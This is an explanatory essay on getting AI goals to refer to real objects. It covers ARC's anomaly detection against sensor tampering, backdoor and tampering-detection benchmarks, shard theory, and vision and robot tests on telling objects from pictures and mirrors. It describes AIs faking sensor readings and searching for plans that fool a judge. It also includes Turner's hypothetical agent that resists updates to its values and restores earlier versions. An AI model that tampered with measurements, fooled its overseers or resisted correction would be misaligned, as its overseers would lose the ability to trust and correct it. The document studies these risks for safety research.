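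If the AI considers holding a photograph to the lens, its world model correctly predicts that the camera will show a strawberry. In training, the model made that prediction because light reflected off a berry on the pedestal and entered the lens. With the photograph, the light reflects off ink on paper instead, so the normal explanation doesn't apply and the check flags the plan, however good the photograph is. The check would also catch a swap of the berry for a copy between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because the berry does, but after the swap it stays the same because somebody imitated the berry's appearance.

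Some fakes may have slipped into the training data, so ARC allows for a small share of bad reasons. In the simplest version, the object can appear for $N$ separate reasons with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The designers choose a number $\varepsilon$ that they believe is larger than the share of bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon) \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

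The check accepts a new case only if every plausibly good set covers it. When a case has a single reason, this means that the reason must account for more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the training cases. Invented numbers show how much depends on clean data:

| Reason a strawberry appears on camera | Share of carefully checked data | Result with ε = 1% | Share of unchecked data | Result with ε = 11% |
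|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket strawberry | 94.5% | Accepted | 85% | Accepted |
| Garden strawberry | 5% | Accepted | 5% | Flagged |
| Plastic copy | 0.5% | Flagged | 10% | Flagged |
| Photograph at the lens | 0% | Flagged | 0% | Flagged |

With unchecked data, the designers have to set $\varepsilon$ above 10% to exclude plastic copies, which also excludes the garden strawberries. If they don't realise how much plastic the data contains and keep $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the check accepts plastic copies. People therefore still have to verify the training examples, for instance by cutting the fruit open, but they wouldn't have to recognise the fakes that a more capable AI might produce later.

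### New ways to get a real strawberry

People sometimes want an AI to do something in a new way, but the check can't easily distinguish new methods they would welcome from those they wouldn't. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, it stayed on camera because nobody touched it. When the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, and the check may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. In the Game of Life, the check would probably flag gliders from a glider gun, a pattern that emits them repeatedly, because all the gliders in training formed by chance.

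ARC proposes using two sensors to separate an object from its history. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of the camera. If it is safe, its presence causes both readings, whether or not somebody tried to steal it. ARC would define the object as the *latest common cause* of the two readings and disregard what led up to it. If a thief fakes both readings, their latest common cause is further back, in the thief's actions.

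To apply this, an algorithm would look for an explanation of both the sensors' agreement in training and each sensor's reading in the new case. It would then check whether that explanation could leave the sensors' agreement in the new case unexplained. This couldn't happen after a clever defence, because both readings depend on the diamond's presence, which also explains why they agree. It could happen after tampering, because the thief's work on the camera explains one reading and the work on the plate explains the other. As of 2022, ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it understood explanations better.

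As with natural latents, a good copy could still pass for a strawberry if both sensors give the same readings for it as for real fruit. The latest common cause of a camera image and a pressure-plate reading could be "a strawberry-shaped red object that weighs 20 grams". ARC's list of observations includes flavour, which would help, but then the AI's model must also predict how the object on the pedestal would taste.

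### When two reasons count as different

If the algorithm could split explanations in any way, it would flag every new trial. Suppose today's trial is the first with a blue cup beside the pedestal. The algorithm could split the normal explanation into one part for trials with the cup and another for trials without it. The second part explains all the training data but doesn't cover today's trial, so the check would flag a real strawberry. ARC hopes to prevent this through the structure of explanations. The argument about light and berries doesn't depend on the cup being absent, so it should also cover trials with a cup. ARC hasn't turned this into a general rule.

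The opposite problem would arise if nothing inside the model distinguished two reasons. A test for prime numbers provides an example. If $n$ is prime, then for any whole number $a$ that isn't a multiple of $n$,

$$a^{\,n-1} \equiv 1 \pmod n$$

which means that $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Fermat's test checks this for random values of $a$. The number 561 isn't prime, because it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes for every $a$ that shares no factor with it. It does so because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. The test performs the same calculation whether its input is a prime or 561, and nothing in that calculation shows which it is. An AI that used the test to search for primes might choose 561 without representing the difference.

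If a world model treated fruit and plastic this way, ARC's check would fail, and so would any other method that relied only on the two reasons being different. Christiano once guessed there was about a 20% chance that efficient tests can always distinguish different mechanisms, in a sense precise and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Mathematicians have found better tests for primes, so the primes example doesn't refute this idea. Strawberries also look easier than primes, because a model that correctly predicts which objects will go mouldy must treat fruit and plastic differently somewhere.

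### Testing the idea

ARC suggested several experiments that don't require a superhuman AI. In one, researchers give a network a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it produce a particular output, and see whether a method can detect when the trigger caused that output. Another uses a small grid world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras and a robber who wakes up after 200 steps. The method has to distinguish cases where the diamond stays put from cases where objects of the same colour and weight replace it. ARC expected ordinary training to solve such small problems, since a network would have little reason to simulate a human in them. The experiments would mainly test whether methods based on explanations work at all.

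In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built a benchmark for *measurement tampering detection*. It consists of four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a method has to determine whether the outcome really occurred or tampering produced the readings. Some of their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, but left considerable room for improvement. The benchmark tested how well researchers could detect tampering with the tools they had. It did not test ARC's explanations, which nobody could compute for a language model.

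### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since concentrated on producing explanations and measuring how good they are. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a concrete standard. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on many random inputs. With $N$ inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. An algorithm that has an explanation of the network $M$ should produce an estimate $G$ that is at least as accurate in about the same time:

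$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{N}$$

An explanation could meet this standard, as written, by stating the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires explanations to give good estimates on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC conjectures that suitable explanations always exist, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. The explanations may be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm will use them. ARC thus gives up the readable world model that Ruthenis and Q Home want.

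ARC expects good explanations to be most useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is $10^{-18}$, and researchers would need about $10^{18}$ random trials to measure it directly. If they know about the three conditions, they can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million trials in total.

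The plan still includes mechanistic anomaly detection. Designers would build a detector that catches catastrophic behaviour and that an AI could fool only deliberately. They would then train the AI to avoid behaviour that sets off the detector or that fails to set it off for an unusual reason.

ARC's main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it, by tracking an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation, over a ten-million-fold range of computation. Some needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same accuracy. They often took longer in practice, because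 ARC hadn't optimised them for real hardware.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no representation of a strawberry to find. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The remaining step is to update the explanation each time training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer where training changes only the final set of weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, describes the system ARC hopes for, which would detect new structure as it forms during training and convert it into advice for the estimating algorithm.

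ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) also seeks outside help, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls handling trained networks "remarkably hard". ARC's *AlgZoo* collects models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have yet to interpret. Any world model that could tell a real strawberry from a plastic one through a webcam would be far larger.

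## The view that training can attach goals to objects without reading the model

The approaches so far all require a person or an algorithm to find the representation of the target object in the AI's world model, or to build it in. Yet some people come to want diamonds without anyone precisely defining "diamond" or inspecting their brains. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks ordinary training could lead an AI to want diamonds too, if the rewards came early enough and in the right circumstances.

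### Rewards beside real diamonds

In 2022 Turner described how this might happen. His imagined AI makes a great many diamonds but may want other things too, unlike Arbital's diamond maximizer, because he thinks an agent devoted to a single quantity is an unnatural thing to aim for. He allows for it killing everyone, since the story is only about whether it ends up wanting diamonds or some correlate of them. He says he is making up plausible details, many of which will be wrong.

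A large network first learns to predict text and images that include more diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point it should have a concept of diamonds much like ours.

The designers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds that it can see. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the approach. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be something like "if a diamond is near, move towards it", because the network already represents whether a diamond is near and only has to connect that representation to its movements. He calls a learned influence on decisions a *shard*, and his broader account of how values develop from such influences is called shard theory.

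A robot that moved towards anything shiny would earn the same rewards, so the designers also penalise the robot for approaching a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs. They could use interpretability to adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. Turner's plan therefore involves some reading of the model, but only to choose good training scenes, and nobody has to extract a concept and install it as the goal.

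For the pedestal task, the designers would add raspberries, photographs and plastic strawberries. But a penalty for plastic helps only if the robot can tell plastic from fruit. Turner also likes the idea of putting a written "diamond" label under the diamond, to activate the concept more strongly. If the label appeared only with real diamonds, though, training could attach the goal to the label instead, so the designers would have to label some of the fakes as well.

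### Why the timing matters

The pessimists argue that when some labels are wrong, the labeller's belief explains the rewards better than the actual strawberry does. Turner relies on the agent forming its first habits before it understands how it is being trained. At that stage it can't approach diamonds just to collect reward, or pretend to care about them. By the time it understands, its habit of approaching diamonds already earns most of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on the agent to replace it.

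Later tasks strengthen the habit. The agent plays simulated chess and solves harder and harder mazes. The tasks require different skills, but each ends beside a diamond. The designers also reward the agent for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to two guaranteed ones, so that it learns to care about the expected number.

We can estimate the effect of an early start with the invented figures from the pessimists' argument, in which labelling mistakes favoured the labeller's belief by about 0.073 bits per trial. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 early trials, which would give the belief an advantage of 4 to 73 bits. If "strawberry" takes 100 fewer bits to refer to, it would still be ahead at the end of this stage. After that, the plan depends on the habit lasting, even if another concept would eventually fit all the rewards better.

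A commenter objects that this can go wrong even if the AI lacks a full model of the labeller, because any simple pattern in her mistakes is enough. If she always accepts plastic strawberries with felt stems, for example, the AI could learn to approach those too. Turner replies that an occasional mistaken reward strengthens the wrong habit only weakly, and that he wants an agent with a strong diamond shard, even if it has other shards too. This is a good answer for accidental button presses but a weaker one for regular mistakes, which strengthen the same wrong habit each time.

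A network first trained on human data learns about diamonds, but also about people, their beliefs and perhaps how they train AIs. Later training could reinforce those other concepts too. Turner expects the diamond concept to be more active than the others when the robot is looking at a diamond, and so to receive most of the reinforcement. Researchers could check this in much weaker systems.

### Whether the goal survives reflection

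In Turner's story, the agent eventually understands its own training well enough to influence it. It predicts that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids updates that would make it care less. It might test each update on a copy of itself, or restore an earlier version if its values drift. By then it also has shards for power, games, reward and human approval. Turner expects the shards to bargain their way to one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds matter most.

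He leaves several questions open, including what happens to an agent's desire to be near diamonds when the agent thought it was a robot but discovers that it is a program running across a server farm. This is the ontology problem again, but now the agent's concept of itself changes.

Soares soon replied that the plan probably wouldn't produce a capable AI. He argued that a robot trained only to approach diamonds never has to learn to think, and that tasks requiring thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his chess games and mazes require thought, and that he doesn't mind if the agent also values understanding.

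Soares also expected the agent to pick up goals about glitter, stones cut in a particular style, or closeness to diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of his main worries, but asked why such goals would replace the diamond goal instead of existing alongside it. He thought fairly simple changes to training could keep the diamond goal strong.

Soares and Turner disagree mainly about what happens when a capable agent examines its own conflicting motives. Soares compares it to a person who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels a slight unease about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but the person may side with the unease after thinking it over. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, he says he expects the first artificial minds to be a mess that sorts itself out in unpredictable ways. Turner accepts that the process is sensitive and would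 like a mathematical theory of how shards form coalitions. But he thinks a strong diamond shard would keep the agent from accepting any settlement that the agent expected to produce few diamonds.

Turner gives a good reason for an agent already governed by its diamond shard to keep it, but less reason to think that this shard will govern the agent when it first reflects. One commenter compares the diamond shard to an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, which a person may plan around without endorsing. The commenter expects the motives most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, to have more influence.

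Other commenters suggested ways to improve the odds. Designers could reward the agent for concluding, while it reflects, that it wants more diamonds. They could also train many agents under different conditions and learn which conditions produce the best diamond-seekers. The person who suggested the second method acknowledged that the agents that seem best may only be better liars. Designers would need reliable interpretability tools to rule that out, so Turner's approach may only postpone the need to read the model.

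### Why not aim at a judge's verdict?

Turner also argues against a common alternative, in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another judges them. If the first part aims for the highest score, it has a reason to look for plans that the judge overrates. People who want white diamonds and people who want pink ones all want diamonds, but an AI that wants a judge to *predict* many diamonds wants something else, even if the judge is usually right.

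Some invented numbers show how searching harder makes this worse. Suppose that one plan in a million gets a higher score than any honest plan, by using a plastic strawberry that fools the judge. If an agent considers $N$ plans at random, its chance of finding at least one such plan is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N$$

With three plans, the chance that at least one fools the judge is about 3 in a million. With ten million plans, it is over 99.99%, and an agent that chooses plans only by their score will choose the plastic strawberry. A better judge makes such plans rarer, but a more capable planner can search through more plans. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge that could withstand the AI making the plans, and about 90% confident even if the judge was somewhat smarter than that AI.

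The argument also applies to ARC's direct translator, the reporter that outputs whether the diamond is really in the vault. An AI whose goal is to make the reporter output "yes" will look for situations where the reporter is wrong.

Turner's alternative is an agent that uses judgements to choose plans but doesn't value the judgements themselves. He imagines a mother who could make her son care either about working hard or about what she would judge to be hard work. If the son cares about her judgement, he has a reason to fool her. The son who cares about working hard notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He wants to learn mathematics, and a plan that only made him feel studious wouldn't achieve that. Similarly, an agent that wants strawberries should reject the photograph if it predicts that no fruit will be on the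 pedestal.

One critic replied that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to choose those plans, and they aren't random. Another pointed out that instilling values has a similar problem, since imperfect rewards can instil the wrong ones. Turner's side answers that rewards have to be right only in situations the agent meets during training, while a judge has to be right about every plan the AI can invent. This is a real advantage, but the agent's concept of a strawberry still has to work in situations it has never met.

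### Concepts that come with language

Turner's robot learned its concepts before it was rewarded. Current language models already seem to understand the ordinary concept of a strawberry well, and usually act on the word as people mean it. Some researchers therefore think much of the pointing problem is easier than the pessimists expected.

Quintin Pope, who also works on shard theory, argues broadly for optimism in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) and puts the risk of doom at about 5%. Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. According to one reader's summary, Pope answers that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reinforce, whereas AIs learn human concepts from their data. The same reader reports Pope as saying that getting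 an AI to duplicate a strawberry should be feasible in principle, but that designers should start with an AI that has broader goals and then modify it, because people's values form around many goals at once and the training data contain far more examples of this than of anyone devoted to a single task.

Matthew Barnett makes a narrower argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He says that MIRI's researchers once expected it to be difficult both to write down a function that captures what people value and to get an AI to care about it. GPT-4, a language model released that year, can already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people can ask it for its judgement. Barnett concludes that writing down the function is less difficult than MIRI thought. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

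In the pedestal case, designers could show a model the scene and ask whether a real strawberry is there. But a model that judges as well as a person can be fooled by whatever fools a person, much like ARC's human simulator. If another AI tries to get a "yes", the model also becomes the kind of judge Turner warns against. Barnett's argument therefore offers an easier way to say what people want, but it would be dangerous for a powerful AI to maximise his function.

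### Understanding and wanting

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that better predictions don't help with that. He later added a note to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that its point was how complicated a thing an AI would have to want, not that an AI couldn't understand it.

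In the same discussion, Turner asked what evidence shows that language models merely predict human preferences and don't share them. He argued that if researchers can change a model's behaviour, that is some evidence they can change its motives. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shares the pessimists' reading, granted that current models care about people's preferences. But he wants powerful AIs to care *robustly*, meaning without competing goals, in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around their restrictions) without help from separate filters.

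Another commenter explained why better concepts might not help. Suppose that training favours goals that are simple to state in terms of the world model, and that two goals fit the rewards equally well. If one takes $\ell_1$ bits to state and the other $\ell_2$, the odds in favour of the first are roughly

$$2^{\,\ell_2-\ell_1}$$

If "strawberry" takes 40 bits to specify and "the labeller believes it is a strawberry" takes 43, the odds are 8 to 1 for the strawberry. A better world model might reduce these to 10 and 13 bits, but the odds would stay the same. Knowing more about strawberries helps only if it shortens the description of the strawberry by more than it shortens the description of the labeller's belief. Turner's plan needs the strawberry concept to be available, which Pope and Barnett show it is, but it also needs rewards that favour that concept over its rivals.

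Yudkowsky sees some hope in language models, because designers might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of an AI's thinking. But he would want a powerful AI to value things like having a low impact on the world, which he says aren't part of everyday human life or the training data. A respondent points out that people do write about these ideas, so designers could use a model's knowledge of them to define a goal, at least approximately. The respondent also asks how well that knowledge would hold up as the AI keeps learning. That question still applies to a goal about strawberries, even though the training data covers them.

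*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, accepts that an AI's behaviour in new situations is harder to predict if its motives are less like ours. But it treats this concern as separate from the book's central argument. The chatbot example from around the turn of 2026 supports the pessimists' distinction, because its critic could use an accurate concept of truth and still learn to favour what the user believes.

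### What the view predicts

If Turner is right, an agent trained with real strawberries should ignore look-alikes, even when they would earn it reward. Suppose a robot learns to fetch strawberries, with raspberries and plastic copies as contrasts, and can tell real fruit from pictures. The experimenters then leave a photograph of a strawberry within easy reach and arrange for it to trigger the reward. The robot should keep fetching strawberries, even when it knows that the photograph would also earn the reward. If it is instead pursuing the reward, or the labeller's belief that it fetched a strawberry, it should switch to the photograph once it understands how the reward works.

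The proposals to read or build a world model don't predict either result, because on those views ordinary training leaves the goal uncertain until someone inspects it. The robot's first choices are the most informative, because if it picks up the photograph by accident and the experimenters keep rewarding it, they are training a new habit. If the robot can't tell the photograph from fruit, choosing the photograph shows only that its world model is poor.

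## Whether vision models and robots tell an object from its picture

Any test of Turner's prediction needs a robot that can tell real fruit from a photograph of it, and the plans to read or build a world model depend on the same ability. Researchers have tested vision models and robots for this ability by showing them pictures, toys and reflections.

### One neuron for a thing, its drawing and its name

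*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes single neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. CLIP is a model that learns from captioned pictures to represent an image and a matching text in similar ways. The best-known of these neurons responds to Spider-Man, and a photograph, a comic drawing or text will activate it, according to Dynamically Typed's newsletter article *Three times Distill*. A strawberry neuron of this kind would be even less discriminating than the merged "strawberry in view" variable, because the written word would activate it too.

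This breadth made CLIP easy to mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note saying "iPod". Several dollar signs over a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

Better-worded prompts later prevented many of these errors. CLIP may therefore have represented an apple with a note on it all along, but could only choose between "apple" and "iPod". A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

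Text can also mislead robots. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines whether text on a sticker in a household scene can make a robot pick up the wrong object, and whether the robot then completes the task with it. If this happened in the pedestal example, the robot would deliver the wrong object without any sign of trouble.

### A direction from real to look-alike

In *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025), Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld tested whether CLIP can tell real things from their look-alikes. They collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories, including dogs, spiders, cars and houses. About 500 show the real thing, and the other 700 show toys, statues, drawings, or chance patterns that resemble it.

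First, CLIP compared each image with two prompts, such as "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog", and chose the closer one. With the best pair of prompts, it was right 81% of the time.

They then looked for the difference in CLIP's representations of the images, each of which is a list of 512 numbers. For each category $k$, they averaged the lists for the look-alikes, averaged the lists for the real things, and subtracted:

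$$\mathbf{d}_k = \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{lookalike},k} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_{\text{real},k}$$

If a toy dog differs from a dog in roughly the way that a toy car differs from a car, these differences should point in similar directions. To check this, Cohen and colleagues left out the category they were testing and averaged the differences for the other 15:

$$\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad K = 16$$

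The direction they used on dogs therefore came only from other categories, such as cats and cars. They classified an image as a look-alike if it scored above a threshold along this direction. They also tried adding the direction to a prompt, which worked best when the direction had about three quarters of the weight.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "look-alike" | about 58% |
| Best pair of prompts | 81% |
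| Direction alone | 88% |
| One prompt combined with the direction | about 95% |

Moving CLIP's representations along this direction also changes the output of other programs that use them. When Cohen and colleagues searched a large image collection for "a photo of a real" member of each category, 66% of the top five results showed the real thing. Moving the query towards "real" raised this to 83%. They also moved the representation of a spider photograph towards "look-alike", and a captioning program then described it as a handmade sculpture of a spider. Larger moves sometimes took the representation out of its original category.

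### What the direction may be tracking

Every "real" item in the collection is a photograph. If someone holds a perfect photograph of a strawberry up to the webcam, CLIP receives the same image as it would from the fruit, so it must give the same score. The direction can separate pictures of dogs from pictures of toy dogs, but it can't show whether there is a dog in front of the camera. On the pedestal, it might help detect a plastic strawberry, but not a good photograph.

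Even with plastic, the direction may track a material or a style. Toy dogs and toy cars both tend to have smooth surfaces, and drawings of any subject have outlines. Leaving out one category doesn't remove these shared cues, because they also appear in the other 15. Cohen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by varying materials, colours, textures, viewpoints and lighting. Their alligator statues, for example, come in several colours and finishes. The direction is therefore unlikely to track a single colour, but it could still track something else that statues share.

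A harder test would use photos whose style suggests the wrong answer, such as real strawberries glazed and photographed on a white background like products in a toy catalogue, and plastic ones among leaves in a garden. If the direction still sorted them correctly, it would be tracking something closer to what people mean by a real strawberry.

The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated, because Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best result, and chose the best weight for each prompt in the same way. This probably makes little difference for the direction alone, since they had only one threshold to choose. The 95% figure depends on more choices, so it is more likely to drop when tested on new images.

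In *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested networks on a task without local cues such as texture. They hid the outline of a square in random black-and-white noise and trained networks to say whether the outline was complete or had one wrong pixel. The networks succeeded on small images, but beyond a certain image size their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Larger networks and more training data only raised the size at which this happened. A plastic strawberry is much easier to detect because its seeds or sheen usually have some visible flaw, but a network that relies on such flaws will have more trouble as the copies improve.

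### Asking what is there and what appears to be there

Some models can answer questions about a picture, so researchers can ask them separately how a thing looks and how it really is. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues did this with optical illusions in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025). In one illusion, two red circles are the same size, but the black circles around them make the left one look bigger. The researchers also drew fake illusions with a similar layout, in which the left circle really is bigger.

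OpenAI's GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, a slightly higher rate than the human participants. For the fake versions of those 21, it answered both correctly only three times. It usually got the appearance right and the reality wrong, as if the image were the famous illusion. People did not make this mistake.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for testing because it shows that a model can answer correctly from memory of familiar examples. A model that has learned that fruit bowls in furniture showrooms hold plastic fruit could catch many fakes, but could also reject a real strawberry that somebody left in such a bowl.

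### Concepts that a model reports as seen

A model might also represent an object as present when neither the object nor a picture of it is there. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, induced this by adding concepts to models' activations, to find out whether a model could tell an added concept from something in the image. Psychologists call this ability in humans reality monitoring.

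For each of 150 concepts, such as "dog", they computed a direction $\hat v$ in the activations and added it to an activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original activation. The prompt told the model that an experimenter might inject a "thought" and that such a thought was separate from the image. It then asked for the main object in the image, whether there was an injected thought, and what it was.

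Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models and concentrated on Gemma-3-27B, which converts an image into 256 pieces and processes them alongside the text. They could therefore add a concept at the positions that hold the image or at those where the model writes its answer. These are some of the results with a blank grey image:

| What they added | Where they added it | Strength | Concept reported as seen | Injection reported |
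|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, from pictures | Image positions | 0.2 | 47% | 0% |
| Random direction | Image positions | 0.8 | 0% | 46% |
| Concept, from words | Answer positions | 0.2 | 23% | 45% |

Gemma therefore often reported a disturbance when the added direction meant nothing, but described a meaningful concept added at the image positions as something it saw. Even at the answer positions, doubling the strength raised the share of concepts reported as seen from 23% to 51%. Removing the sentence in the prompt that said thoughts are separate from the image raised the share from 23% to 65%.

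The effect also appears when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took 108 ordinary photographs, chose an object absent from each, and added that object's direction at the image positions. When they asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption, 87% of the captions mentioned the absent object. None did without the intervention, or when they added a random direction or an unrelated concept instead. This was the most effective intervention they report. Adding the same direction at the answer positions, with the same strength, produced only 5%.

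The simplest explanation is that Gemma has no separate marker for presence, so it treats any concept active at the image positions as seen. That would match the merged "strawberry in view" variable.

But the directions they added at the image positions came from Gemma's activations while it processed pictures. If Gemma does mark content as seen, those directions may have included the mark. Directions derived from words, added at the same positions, never made Gemma report the concept. Gemma may therefore represent content from pictures and from words differently, at least in its earlier layers.

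Direct questions also gave a different result from captions. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked whether the absent object was in the photograph, the share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to at most 19%, and unrelated or random directions had similar effects. Some information about what was in the photograph therefore seems to have survived the intervention and affected the answers. Designers who wanted a presence variable would need to find out what information the model uses to answer the direct question but not to write the caption.

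They may have found only a variable for what a picture shows. An image generator made the pictures that supplied the concept directions, so no real dog or pizza was photographed, yet Gemma named the object correctly in 147 of 150. In this experiment, "seen" means only "in the picture". Robots offer a better test of physical presence, because a robot that reaches for a picture can't pick up the object shown.

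### Reaching for a photograph

The experiment closest to the pedestal example used laundry detergent. It tested vision-language-action models, which are built on models trained on images and text and control robots by turning camera views and instructions into movements. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to take detergent from a moving conveyor belt and pack it in a box. They then replaced the detergent with a screen showing a photograph of it. The difference was obvious from the side, but from the camera's position above the belt, the photograph looked very much like real detergent.

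OpenVLA and DexVLA, two controllers that used ordinary camera images, tried to grasp the detergent on the screen, and DexVLA did so repeatedly. PointVLA, which adds depth-sensor data to DexVLA, did not reach for it.

Li and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the photograph test, though they report results from 11 attempts with each controller for the packing task itself. The photograph test therefore shows that the failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often depth data prevents it.

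A robot may also reach for the screen out of a habit of grasping, without having mistaken the photograph for detergent. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test in which a robot sees a single object and is told to pick up a different one, with 20 attempts for each combination. It concludes that training these models only to predict actions encourages "almost unconditional grasping behavior". A robot with that habit might grasp at any picture on the screen. Showing it a picture of a shoe or an empty belt would help distinguish the habit from a mistake about detergent.

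### A better sensor or a better world model?

PointVLA's design suggests that it succeeds mainly because of its depth sensor. A small network feeds the depth data into five of the 32 blocks that generate the robot's movements, but not into the part of the model that interprets images and instructions. PointVLA therefore doesn't need a better concept of detergent. The movement blocks only have to learn to close the gripper where a surface sticks up.

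Another of Li and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They trained robots to pick up bread from a 3 mm layer of foam, then tested them with a 52 mm layer. The controllers without depth data pushed down towards the old height, while PointVLA adjusted. In both experiments, PointVLA had better information about where the surfaces were. It would presumably pick up a plaster strawberry, because the plaster's surface is where a real strawberry's would be.

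Better sensors are sometimes necessary, but DexVLA already had more information than one view from above. It had cameras on the robot's wrists, and its gripper kept closing without picking anything up. In a good model of physical objects, each failed grasp would lower the probability that the detergent was there. DexVLA's repeated attempts are better evidence of a poor world model than its first attempt, although a controller that acts only on its current view can't learn from a failed grasp. The agent in the photograph example also had to consider its whole history.

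### Mirrors

A mirror is a harder test for depth sensors than a screen, because reflective surfaces make their readings unreliable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, placed mirrors in a simulated robot workspace and compared performance on eight tasks. They tested five controllers, including one in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra operates the robot through a set of tools. Each controller made 120 attempts in each setting, apart from Astra, which made 40. These are the success rates:

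| Controller | No mirror | One upright mirror | Two upright mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with non-reflective panels of the same size. Going by their counts, WALL-OSS succeeded about 26% of the time with one plain panel, compared with 22% with one mirror. Most of the drop in success with a single mirror therefore came from the panel's presence rather than its reflections. The reflections mattered more with two panels. Awomo-0.5 succeeded about 39% of the time with two plain panels and 7% with two mirrors.

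The mirrored tabletop is the clearer test because it adds reflections without adding an obstacle. On three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 98% to 4%, and in 96% of its attempts the gripper closed and lifted with no target inside it. Liu and colleagues found a similar decline on a physical robot arm, where a controller called π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of 40 attempts on an ordinary table and 27.5% on a mirrored one. But a shiny table also looks unlike anything in most training data, and these tests did not control for that.

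A robot that fails a grasp may have been aiming at the reflection, or it may have misjudged the position of the real object, which is also in view. Liu and colleagues found behaviour consistent with both explanations. With two upright mirrors, for example, some failing robots spent much longer pressing against a mirror than against a plain panel, as they would if reaching for something behind the glass. But this comparison covers only six or seven failures for each controller.

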